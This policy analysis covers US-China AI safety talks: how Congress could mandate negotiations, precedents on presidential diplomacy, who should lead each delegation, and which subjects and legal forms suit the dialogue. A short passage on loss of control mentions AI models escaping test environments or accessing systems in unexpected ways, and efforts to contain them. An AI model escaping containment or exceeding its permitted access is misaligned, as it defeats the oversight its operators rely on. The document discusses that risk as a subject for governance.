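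The easiest route in December would be to add the mandate to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, usually the annual defence act or an appropriations act. The Baumgartner amendment and the House budget draft therefore started with an advantage over the free-standing bills. Negotiators from the two chambers can add text that neither chamber debated on its own, but they can also quietly drop text, and a duty to negotiate with China would be easy to drop.

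Liccardo may have a better chance next year. Democrats will control the House from January, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, and Lieu, a California Democrat who wants strong AI testing rules, will join the party's leadership. Gregory Meeks, who led the House letter asking for AI diplomacy, is the obvious candidate to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee. A House majority can schedule hearings and pass a bill, but Trump would still have to sign it or let it become law, or both chambers would have to override his veto. A Democratic House could have more success by adding reporting requirements to a budget that Trump needs.

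### The sea turtle case

Even a signed law might not work as its authors intended. In 1989 Congress passed section 609 of a spending act to protect sea turtles that drown in shrimp nets. It ordered the Secretary of State to "initiate negotiations as soon as possible" with foreign governments for protection agreements. It also banned shrimp imports from countries whose fishing harmed the turtles, unless the US government certified that those countries had adequate protections.

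The Earth Island Institute, a Californian environmental group, sued to make the Secretary open the negotiations and to make the government enforce the import ban more widely. In *Earth Island Institute v. Christopher* (1993), the federal appeals court for the western states refused the first request. It reasoned that the Constitution gives the president the power to negotiate with foreign governments, so Congress could not compel him to begin talks and a court could not order them. It sent the dispute over imports to the Court of International Trade, which specialises in customs law.

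But the claim about imports succeeded. In December 1995, the trade court ordered the government to apply the shrimp ban worldwide starting the following May. Countries that wanted to sell shrimp to Americans began to require devices that let turtles escape from nets. In 1996, the United States and a group of Latin American countries completed a convention on protecting sea turtles. The ban probably helped, though the United States was already working with some of those countries.

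Asian exporters challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. Its appeals body criticised the United States in 1998 for negotiating seriously in the Americas but not with the countries that had complained. American officials then supported talks on turtles around the Indian Ocean, and a non-binding memorandum followed in 2001. Trade pressure therefore helped bring about negotiations in two regions, although an American court would not order the Secretary to negotiate.

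The State Department would probably cite this case against any law that ordered it to negotiate over AI. The ruling binds only federal courts in the western states, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can order the president to open talks. It came closest in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), a dispute over passports for Americans born in Jerusalem. The majority wrote that the president has the sole power to negotiate treaties but rejected the government's broader claim that he controls the whole of foreign policy. Defenders of congressional power can add that Congress has given presidents detailed objectives for trade negotiations for decades, and presidents have generally worked with them. But those presidents wanted the negotiations and needed Congress to approve the results.

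A court might dismiss a lawsuit over an AI mandate before reaching these questions, because the plaintiff would have to show a personal injury from the department's failure to negotiate with China. That is much harder than showing an injury from a ban on shrimp.

Congress can restrict chip exports by law. It could bar sales to China until China accepted rules on AI testing, much as it barred shrimp imports until fishing countries protected turtles. A court could enforce such a ban, which makes it the strongest legal tool Congress has here. But most American participants in the debate reject trading chips for safety.

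### The Wolf Amendment dispute

Congress has also tried to forbid talks with China, and the president resisted that too. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote the budgets of NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In April 2011 he secured a clause in a spending act that barred both agencies from using funds to cooperate or coordinate bilaterally with China in any way, unless a later law specifically authorised it.

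The next month John Holdren, the director of the science office and Obama's science adviser, took part in talks with Chinese officials in Washington. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other departments treat as binding, defended him in September, concluding that the clause was unconstitutional where it stopped officials from conducting diplomacy on the president's behalf. It argued that the president decides who speaks for the country and about what, and that Congress could not use its control of money to take that decision away from him.

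The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, reached the opposite conclusion in October. It found that Holdren's office had spent about $3,500 in violation of the clause, and so had broken the law against spending money that Congress has not made available. It did not rule on the constitutional argument, because it presumes that a law passed by Congress and signed by the president is valid. No court ever settled the matter.

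Congress then cut the science office's budget by about a third for the following year. It also renewed the restriction in a milder form, which allows contact if the office certifies in advance that there is no risk of passing on sensitive technology. So even if a president's lawyers can keep Congress from blocking a meeting, Congress can still cut the budget of the office that held it.

Congress has kept versions of the Wolf Amendment in later spending laws, which could complicate the AI dialogue. The amendment covers the White House science office, now under Michael Kratsios, but not the State Department or CAISI. Kratsios's staff may therefore need to certify their part in any bilateral work with China. A mandate that named the office as a participant could supply the specific authorisation the amendment requires. A mandate that didn't mention it might exclude the president's own AI advisers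 from the talks.

### Drafting a mandate that works

For a drafter who wants talks, weaker verbs are more useful than "shall negotiate", the strongest verb, as the table shows.

| Wording | What it could compel | Legal weakness | How evasion would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall negotiate" | Formal talks, if China attends | The president's lawyers can treat it as advice, and courts are unlikely to enforce it | One short meeting, with AI last on the agenda, that officials call a negotiation |
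| "Shall seek to negotiate" | A real proposal to the other government | The same objection, though there is less to object to | A vague letter, or a proposal with conditions that Beijing is certain to refuse |
| "Shall report on efforts" | A document by a fixed date | Little, though the president may withhold some details of diplomacy | Late reports, repeated text, no names or dates, or everything in a classified annex |

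Suppose Congress passes a law in March 2027, and over the next year the department only sends a letter from the embassy in Beijing, proposing to discuss AI testing at a convenient time. The Chinese foreign ministry doesn't answer. If the law says the department "shall negotiate", the department has not complied. But this wording, the strongest of the three, makes compliance depend on Beijing, so the department can use a Chinese refusal as a complete excuse. If the law says "shall seek to negotiate", the department can claim that the letter was an attempt, and critics can only argue that it was a poor one. If the law says "shall report on efforts", the department complies by describing the letter. Congress then learns that American diplomats wrote one letter in twelve months, and it can call the Secretary to a hearing to ask why.

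Signing statements are another reason not to rely on "shall negotiate." Presidents who object to part of a bill often sign it and publish a statement of how they will interpret it. When Obama signed a large spending act in March 2009, he stated that he would not treat its provisions on negotiations with foreign governments as limits on his power to negotiate. Trump could sign a bill containing "shall negotiate" and announce the same day that he regards the phrase as advice. He would find it harder to dismiss a deadline for a report, since Congress needs information to write laws and budgets, and presidents accept most reporting duties.

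Reports alone have a poor record, however. The Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that the State Department was years behind with a report on weapons-related trade that the law required every six months. The workable approach is to combine a modest duty to try with a report specific enough to expose a failure to try. The central clause could read:

> Not later than 60 days after enactment, the President, acting through the Secretary of State, shall seek to open negotiations with the Government of the People's Republic of China on methods for testing frontier models before release. Every 90 days thereafter, the Secretary shall submit a report listing each meeting, the officials and technical staff who attended for each side, each side's proposals, and the reason for any cancellation.

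The phrase "the President, acting through the Secretary of State" weakens the constitutional objection by recognising that the president conducts diplomacy. It also makes the State Department answerable to Congress even if Bessent keeps leading the talks. The list of what each report must contain matters more than the verb in the mandate, because without a required list of meetings the department could write "we continue to engage with our counterparts" every time, even if no meetings had taken place. If the technical column is always empty, members will know that diplomats are holding these talks without people who run evaluations.

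Some of the contents would have to be classified, because Chinese officials would read anything the department published. Presidents have also guarded negotiating papers since George Washington refused in 1796 to give the House his instructions for the Jay Treaty with Britain. A drafter could require the department to publish the dates and attendance of talks but let it put the proposals in a classified annex. Baumgartner's amendment would similarly allow a classified annex, but only to protect intelligence sources and methods.

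Congress could make the deadlines harder to ignore by withholding part of the travel budget of the Secretary's office until the first report arrives. In the defence act of December 2025, it held back a quarter of the travel money for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until he handed over unedited video of strikes on boats. But a Secretary who dislikes the mandate may simply travel less. It would be safer to give the work its own funds, for instance enough to pay CAISI testers and interpreters for several rounds of talks, since officials rarely like to return unspent money and explain why.

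It would also help to let the president waive the duty for six months at a time by telling Congress in writing that talks would harm national security. A reluctant president might otherwise ignore the law and cite the sea turtle case, and a waiver gives him a lawful way out that he has to explain. If he used it every six months, Congress would have a written record of his decision not to talk.

Since the two governments mean different things by "responsible", the drafters would also need to define the subject of the talks more precisely. Otherwise the department could count a speech about American values, or a complaint to Beijing about surveillance, as promoting responsible AI development. If the law named testing before release and the reporting of serious incidents, readers of the first report could tell whether anyone had raised either subject.

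## Choosing who negotiates on each side

A law addressed to the Secretary of State would not decide who negotiates with the Chinese officials. The State Department, the National Security Council (NSC), Treasury and Commerce could each lead, but each lacks something the talks need. The officials who know how to test AI models have little power over developers or policy, and the officials with that power can't judge a test. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after the May summit and before the September session, calls this the "expertise-authority gap", which also exists in Beijing.

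### The four American candidates

| Possible lead | Authority | Technical staff | Chinese counterpart | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | Oversight of science agreements, the embassy in Beijing | Few, and no model testers | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Towards agreed wording and the interests of allies |
| NSC | Settles disputes between departments for the president | A handful of specialists | The Communist Party's foreign affairs office | Towards threats and secrecy |
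| Treasury | Sanctions, limits on investment in Chinese technology | None who test models | Vice Premier He Lifeng and the finance ministry | Towards a wider economic deal |
| Commerce | Export controls | CAISI, the government's largest group of testers | Ministry of Commerce, but no equivalent of CAISI | Towards chip policy |

Commerce is an obvious candidate because CAISI belongs to it, but CAISI can only make recommendations, and developers work with it voluntarily. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations for a while. A Chinese institute might reasonably wonder who its counterpart would be. Commerce also runs the chip controls, so a delegation under its Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would give China a reason to raise them at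 every session.

The NSC can make departments cooperate, and it co-led the Geneva talks in 2024, but most of its senior staff leave with the president who appointed them. The choice between the NSC and the State Department can matter less than the table suggests, because one person can hold senior posts in both. In May 2025, Trump made Rubio acting national security adviser while keeping him as Secretary of State.

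Treasury got the job because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations with China, which Bessent already ran. A senior official told Axios that Bessent's prominence in the administration's dealings with China made it logical for him to join the AI talks, according to TRT Haber's *ABD, Çin ile yapay zekanın "ortak risklerini" görüşmeye açık olduğunu açıkladı*. China seems to have wanted him too. Before the May summit, it suggested a formal channel led by Bessent and its vice finance minister, Liao Min, according to a single source in a Reuters report published in Deccan Herald as *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push*.

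The arrangement gives the talks a lead negotiator whom the president listens to. But Treasury has never had a major role on AI, and Asia Society expects coordinating so many agencies to stretch Bessent's small staff. A dispute over tariffs could also cancel an AI session held in the same building on the same day. So far the two subjects have stayed fairly separate. Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda when the delegations discussed AI in New York, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

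Treasury's lead is hardest to defend on military questions. Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but neither Bessent nor He Lifeng has any authority over armed forces. Only the two defence establishments could turn the understanding into orders.

### The State Department's part

The State Department's most visible work on AI in 2026 has been with countries other than China. Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs, runs Pax Silica, a group of countries trying to secure AI supply chains. He and representatives of five partner countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025. In the agreement that Beijing criticised in November, the group's members promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*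 (2026). The department has said that Pax Silica isn't meant to isolate any country, but Chinese officials would still find it odd to discuss shared safety practices with the man who leads it. Asia Society also noticed little sign that he had worked on the governance of frontier models.

A second difficulty is that Rubio's 2025 reorganisation split responsibility for AI within the department. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which Fick used to run, now answers to Helberg. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats, under the under secretary for arms control and international security, deals with hostile uses of technology such as cyberattacks and weaponised AI. The position held by the special envoy who co-led the Geneva talks ended with the change of administration. A mandate naming only "the Secretary of State" would therefore start an argument about which under secretary is responsible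 for it.

The economic side knows the companies, but its priority is Pax Silica. Asia Society considers the arms control side best suited to handle escalation and military risk, but doubts that arms control methods would suit rules for testing and releasing commercial products, because so much money is involved. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. This suggests that the economic side should negotiate a best-practice agreement, with the arms control side involved when the subject is military.

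The State Department's best role is probably the routine work of keeping the talks going. Bessent could remain the political lead while department officials keep the record and handle the work between sessions, as they do in ordinary negotiations. Both lead negotiators will eventually leave. He Lifeng, born in 1955, will be well past the party's customary retirement age when it chooses new leaders in 2027. If the working files are kept in Bessent's office, his successor may not know what the two sides promised.

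### What each Chinese body can promise

China's official negotiators have much the same problem as the Americans, because the bodies that meet foreigners mostly can't instruct the bodies that control AI. According to Asia Society, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the regulators and planners. The ministry depends on outside scholars, especially at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

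| Body | What it could commit to | Where its word would run out |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Meetings, a contact point, agreed wording, positions at the United Nations | Orders to regulators or developers |
| Cyberspace Administration | Security checks on AI services offered to the Chinese public | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Technical standards for industry | Intelligence and military uses |
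| Ministry of Science and Technology | Joint research and money for safety work | Conditions on releasing a model |
| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning ministry) | Plans for data centres and investment | Judgements about whether a model is dangerous |
| Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission (the party's foreign affairs office) | A political line on the United States that ministries will follow | Technical detail |
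| China AI Safety and Development Association | Exchanges among its own researchers | Anything on behalf of the government or companies |

The Cyberspace Administration would matter most to an agreement on testing before release. It already runs the security assessments for public AI services, so it could add a test without waiting for a new law. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a post on the party commission above it, and Asia Society expects the agency's warnings about AI to reach top leaders quickly.

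He Lifeng handles finance, commerce and trade talks with the United States, while another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology policy. He Lifeng could promise that China will attend and listen, but a promise about how Chinese laboratories behave would need support from Ding's side of the government, and probably Cai's as well. His personal connections in the planning ministry may help him get that support. An official from the Cyberspace Administration joining him at the talks would be one sign of a serious Chinese offer.

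The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network founded in February 2025, is a different kind of mismatch for CAISI. Despite the apparent resemblance, the association does no testing itself, although some of its members do, including Shanghai AI Lab. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner for CAISI, an agency of that department. CAISI would probably do better to deal with one or two members that run evaluations than with the whole association.

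### The Geneva delegations

Tarun Chhabra of the NSC and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American team in Geneva in May 2024. The White House said its own staff and staff from the State and Commerce Departments went with them. China sent people from every body in the table above except the AI safety association, which did not yet exist.

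China's team was nominally broader and included regulators, but China chose its lead from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than its arms control department. Geopolitechs reads this as a sign that Beijing saw AI mainly as a way to stabilize relations with the United States, as climate talks once had. A diplomat responsible for those relations will naturally raise the largest complaint in them, which on AI was chips. The choice of lead therefore helps explain the mismatch that McGuire and Singer describe.

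Neither list included the armed forces, although the only concrete commitment the two presidents made that year, in Lima, concerned nuclear weapons. The US Energy Department was also missing, though its nuclear security agency had started evaluating Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting the month before, to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. No other part of the American government had that experience, and the Chinese side had no comparable agency to share it with.

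Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva channel mainly on its staffing by generalists. Some evidence supports this. Commerce's AI Safety Institute, which had testers, survived the change of president under a new name, while the envoy's position disappeared. The second round had also fallen through before Biden left office. But Trump could have dropped a channel staffed by engineers just as easily.

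### Asia Society's proposed structure

Asia Society expects a structure with several layers over at least one or two years. Expert bodies would compare ways of evaluating models, and security and diplomatic officials would oversee those bodies and decide what to do with the results. The first agreements would be narrow, covering dangers both governments already accept. Loss of control over AI would be a more ambitious subject for later.

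Before negotiations could work, Washington would need one person who can call on every agency and talk to the developers, and Beijing would need to concentrate its scattered testing capacity in fewer institutions and give them some authority. Both governments would also need to keep the same negotiators in place long enough to get to know each other, which is difficult for the United States because its administration can change every four years.

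Asia Society's proposal names cybersecurity and biological misuse as the first subjects, but it also calls cyber particularly sensitive because of Chinese hacking of American infrastructure. It suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers may be the most tractable early agenda, since neither government wants that knowledge to spread. That agenda is the better place to start, because a tester who explains how a model finds software flaws reveals something about his own country's active hackers.

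Secrecy could also limit what the experts can say. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process, led by the national security agencies with CAISI's help, to decide when a model's cyber abilities are advanced enough to need government attention. American officials could ask China to adopt a similar threshold, but they couldn't say what the American threshold is.

In October, Trump gave Washington a single coordinator, though not the kind Asia Society had in mind, by putting Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a White House "Super Intelligence Force". KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the other members he named, who come from the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Defense Department. Trump described the group's work as covering companies, consumers and religious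 organisations, and didn't mention foreign governments. Asia Society had argued that the National Security Agency was a poor fit for the first stage of talks with China because it is an intelligence body. The same reasoning applies to Clayton, who heads all American intelligence.

### The companies

Most people who understand frontier models work for the laboratories that build them. A delegation without their knowledge may propose a test that no laboratory can run, or accept a Chinese proposal that sounds harmless but would expose a trade secret. Asia Society therefore wants a formal way for input to come from the laboratories and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which American developers share safety methods.

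The companies also have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China and want the United States to keep its lead, but they also call for cooperation with China on safety, according to The New Indian Express' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*. These positions can be sincere and still suit the companies. For example, a rule requiring every developer to run expensive tests would burden a rich laboratory less than a small competitor. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, travelled to Beijing with Trump in May, when the chips his company hoped to sell were likely to be discussed.

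It would be safer to keep company staff out of the delegation and consult them before and after each session. CAISI could send several developers the same written questions, remove anything that identifies a product from their answers, and pass the answers to the negotiators. This would be slower, and the negotiators would still need a tester with them who can follow up when a Chinese engineer says something unexpected.

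Beijing has its own channel to foreign business. On 13 October Ding discussed AI governance with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school, which Tim Cook of Apple chairs. Ding welcomed the members' support for China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). American executives were hearing about the organization from a member of China's top leadership, while their own government opposes bodies of this kind.

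Chinese laboratories probably work less closely with their government's testers than American ones do. The Chinese association appears to have good relations with the leading developers, but Asia Society found nothing comparable to the close working contact between CAISI's testers and American laboratories. A Chinese delegation may therefore know less about its own companies' models than the Americans assume.

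### Unofficial talks

Experts outside government can try out an idea before any official has to defend it. Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1 and talks solely between outside experts Track 2. Track 1.5 talks include both groups, with officials often attending in a personal capacity. Participants don't have to produce a public text, so they can say which parts of their government's position are firm.

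The restoration of military contacts shows how Track 2 talks can feed into official ones. China cut off the contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's NSC, told NPR that the U.S. side used Track 2 meetings to suggest how senior the resumed talks should be and what they should cover. Officials then took those ideas into formal negotiations, and Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to resume contact. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, says years of quiet Track 2 discussion also made the Lima promise on nuclear weapons possible. He took part in Track 2 talks on military AI, so he may overrate them, but a sentence that two rival presidents approved must have needed some preparation.

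Several such talks now cover AI. The National Committee on US-China Relations, which Beran is to lead, runs some of them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research centre, holds an economic dialogue that includes AI. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, joined several discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and found them "very substantive". Scientists have their own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Western colleagues signed statements on red lines. The Xiangshan Forum, a yearly defence conference in Beijing for officials and scholars, is closer to Track 1.5. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, called there in September for the two governments to build up their dialogue on AI.

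Ideas from these circles sometimes match what officials later do. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who has taken part in Track 2 talks on AI, told AFP in May, in a report carried by Malay Mail, that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The New York session in September divided the subjects that way, though the idea may not have come from him.

Unofficial talks work only if officials listen to the participants afterwards. Some participants say the Trump administration listens to them less than earlier administrations did. According to Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers even at international conferences. Chinese participants also need permission from their superiors, which is why Chan thinks an official dialogue matters even if it achieves little at first. A mandate could help at almost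 no cost by requiring a State Department official and a CAISI tester to attend the unofficial talks, or at least to hear from people who did.

### Signs of a badly built delegation

An outsider could spot most of these faults from attendance lists and the public accounts of each session.

- Both sides' accounts repeat what their officials had already said in public. The Geneva readouts were mostly of this kind. A useful session leaves questions that someone has to answer at the next one.
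- Nobody has the job of staying in touch between meetings. In mid-November the planned incident channel was still not working, and the two governments relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push*. A Treasury Secretary is the wrong person to ask what a test result meant.
- Nobody in the room has ever evaluated a model.
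- The body that would have to keep the promise is absent, as the armed forces were when Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions.
- The lead negotiator answers the same proposal at two meetings running by saying that another ministry must decide. Once is normal.
- Most of the names change from one session to the next, so the first hour goes on introductions.
- One side turns every question about testing into a question about chips. It has probably sent the people who prepared for a different negotiation.

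## Choosing the subjects and the legal form

When a reporter in Shenzhen asked Trump what minimal safeguards on AI would mean, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, a Czech news report. That leaves the choice of subjects to the delegations. A short list will serve them better than a long one, because few officials on either side can discuss AI testing in detail. Four questions help to sort the candidates:

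- Do both governments already name the risk? If they don't, the first year goes on persuading one of them that it exists.
- Can experts discuss it without passing on much capability?
- Could anyone notice if a government broke its word?
- Would the subject survive quarrels over chips and Taiwan?

Quarrels over Taiwan have stopped talks on unrelated subjects. After Pelosi's visit in August 2022, China suspended cooperation on climate change and illegal drugs as well as military contacts. In July 2024 it halted consultations on arms control because Washington was selling weapons to Taiwan. Yet Xi accepted the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons four months later. A government can suspend meetings more easily than it can disown a sentence it has already endorsed.

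Disputes over chips have done less damage so far. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI only days after the new American chip rule. China made that promise even though its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that same week. The AI dialogue has not yet been through a crisis over Taiwan.

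### What the two countries' documents have in common

Reading the two governments' documents side by side can show which risks both name. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 texts, 30 Chinese and 14 American, gathered in April 2024. They include regulations, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers, and the reports that developers publish with new models.

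Researchers fluent in both languages read the texts line by line. They labelled each relevant passage with the risk it described or the governance method it proposed, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. This gave them 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two authors then separately graded the overlap in each category as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

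| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, failure in unusual conditions, systems that nobody can explain | Evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on inputs such as computing power |

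The strong overlaps are mostly on matters where neither government needs the other's cooperation. Reliability may be an exception. MacCarthy and Schonander put it on their short list for the dialogue because defective code or mistaken advice from a model could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. There is only moderate overlap on the dangers that led the two governments to start talks.

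Shared words are weak evidence of agreement. Both countries' evaluators test for dangerous chemistry, for example, but a leading Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. It tested whether the model produces forbidden text, while the test in the American documents was whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than the internet already does. A model could pass either test and fail the other. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese text on AI *anquan* may be mainly about censorship.

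The sources are another problem. Companies wrote 13 of the 30 Chinese documents, and a white paper from Alibaba doesn't commit the Chinese state. On the American side, 161 of the 189 passages came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order on AI that Trump revoked in 2025, so some of the agreement has probably disappeared. Trump's AI Action Plan directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk, which makes bias an unpromising subject now. The same plan kept evaluations for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Siddiqui and colleagues also acknowledge that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. Their comparison is most useful for warning negotiators where the two sides use the same word to mean different things.

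### One risk in two official texts

The two governments describe the risk of biological and chemical misuse of AI in nearly the same terms. A Chinese standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The first version warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI likewise lists easier access to information or design abilities for such weapons as a risk.

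The Chinese framework tells developers to keep sensitive information about these weapons out of their training data. The second draft of NIST's misuse guidance, from January 2025, focuses instead on measuring the danger before release, including how much a model would add to what an attacker could already do. Developers remove data early, and outsiders can't easily see whether they have. Removal may also fail, since a model can combine harmless facts into a dangerous answer. Measurement comes late, when the developer has already spent the money and wants to release the model.

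Negotiators needn't choose between the two. They could write that a released model should not significantly help a non-expert make such a weapon, and let each country decide how its developers meet that standard. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) similarly suggests that governments can agree on shared protocols more easily when the text specifies outcomes rather than actions.

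China's commitment to the subject may be less firm than the framework suggests. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the same committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft of another standard, for generative AI services, but removed the mention from a later draft. An American delegation should ask why the committee removed it.

### How much capability a subject gives away

Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of safety research in which a government would risk least by working with a rival. They considered four risks. The work could make AI more powerful everywhere, or help the rival more than the government itself. It could expose secrets about other things, such as the weak points of an electricity grid. It could also let the rival plant a hidden flaw in a shared tool.

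They then judged four kinds of work against these risks. Shared protocols did well because writing them mostly means recording what both sides already know. Verification research also did well because a claim, such as how much computing power a developer used, can be confirmed without revealing anything else. Shared infrastructure and evaluations looked riskier because computers and software built for safety research can also serve other research, and a good test may teach a rival how to get more out of its own models.

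The paper's judgements aren't based on measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation. A protocol that records common knowledge is safe to discuss partly because it changes little. Saad Siddiqui helped lead both this paper and the comparison of documents, so they aren't independent support for talks.

How much a discussion reveals also depends on how advanced the technology is. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. The United States later refused China's request for help with such locks. Advice on containing AI agents may be easy to share now but much harder in three years.

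### Six candidates

| Subject | Both name the risk | Little capability changes hands | A breach would show | Survives quarrels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping powerful models from non-state groups | Yes, but neither wants to restrict open models | Mostly | If someone publishes a model, but rarely after a theft | Doubtful |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Yes | If testers withhold dangerous details | Partly | Probably |
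| Human control over nuclear use | Yes, in a shared sentence | Yes | No | The sentence, though perhaps not the talks |
| Human control over other military decisions | Only in vague terms | Yes | Rarely | Doubtful |
| Loss of control over AI agents | Yes | Mostly | Often, on the victim's network | Probably |
| A limit on the pace of development | No | Not if inspectors must see data centres | With difficulty | No |

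**Biological and chemical misuse** is the best place to start. Neither government gains if a terrorist group makes a pathogen, whatever is happening over Taiwan. Singer would exclude from the talks the prompts that get a model to disclose sensitive data and the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models. The two sides could still discuss subjects such as which kinds of help count as dangerous and how to organise a team that tries to make a model misbehave. Outsiders could also catch some failures, because leading Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download and test.

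**Loss of control over agents** comes close behind, and both governments now mention it. On 3 December the White House announced that six companies would set up internal controls so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Chinese concern is newer. Siddiqui and colleagues found only some evidence of it in documents from 2024 and earlier, but Chinese standards guidance now covers models that escape from test environments. Bucknall and colleagues think that comparing ways to supervise and contain AI reveals less than comparing tests of the models themselves. The main doubt about cooperating here is that an agent that reliably follows orders is also a better commercial product, and perhaps a better weapon.

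**Keeping models from non-state groups** was the purpose Bessent gave in May. A terrorist can steal a model or download one that its developer has published. Talks on protecting model weights could work, since both countries' documents stress preventing theft. Restrictions on publishing would be much harder to agree on, since both countries favour open models.

American precautions against dangerous users also exclude China. MacCarthy and Schonander describe Project Glasswing, which lets 150 organisations in 15 countries use Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in their software. None of the organisations is Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials may therefore find it hard to tell whether such restrictions are aimed at terrorists or at China.

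The United States and China have already agreed on a sentence about **human control over nuclear use**. Diplomats could clarify, for instance, whether it covers systems that warn of an attack. China's reaction to the Taiwan arms sales suggests that regular talks on this subject would be fragile.

**Human control over other military decisions** is covered by much less agreed wording. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account of Shenzhen set no limits on military systems. China also stayed out of the American-led political declaration on military AI, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *State Officials Talk AI on the Hill* (2024). The American position is looser than Bessent made it sound, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and leaves room for argument about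 what is appropriate.

**A limit on the pace of development** should stay off the first agenda. Neither government has proposed one, and Trump has spoken against anything that would slow American companies. American chip controls already limit China's pace, so any discussion of pace would quickly turn to chips. The senators who want a mutual pause would do better to ask for research on how to verify one.

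### Five legal forms

The form should suit the subject, and a subject can move from one form to another as trust grows.

A joint statement is the quickest form of agreement and not always the weakest. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in Geneva that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the sentence in Shenzhen 41 years later. The binding treaty on medium-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 lasted only until 2019, when the United States withdrew. The 1985 sentence has lasted partly because it requires nothing of the governments that repeat it, so its survival is little evidence of how they have behaved.

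A separate non-binding instrument, such as a memorandum, can contain more detail. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which governments pursue the same goal separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. A joint statement is enough for coordination, but collaboration needs names, dates and rules on who keeps the data, which belong in a memorandum. Negotiators can still finish one quickly. In 2015 Xi's security chief, Meng Jianzhu, visited Washington only about two weeks before the two presidents announced their pledge on commercial hacking. Other agreements take longer. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*), and the officers working on it first met in November.

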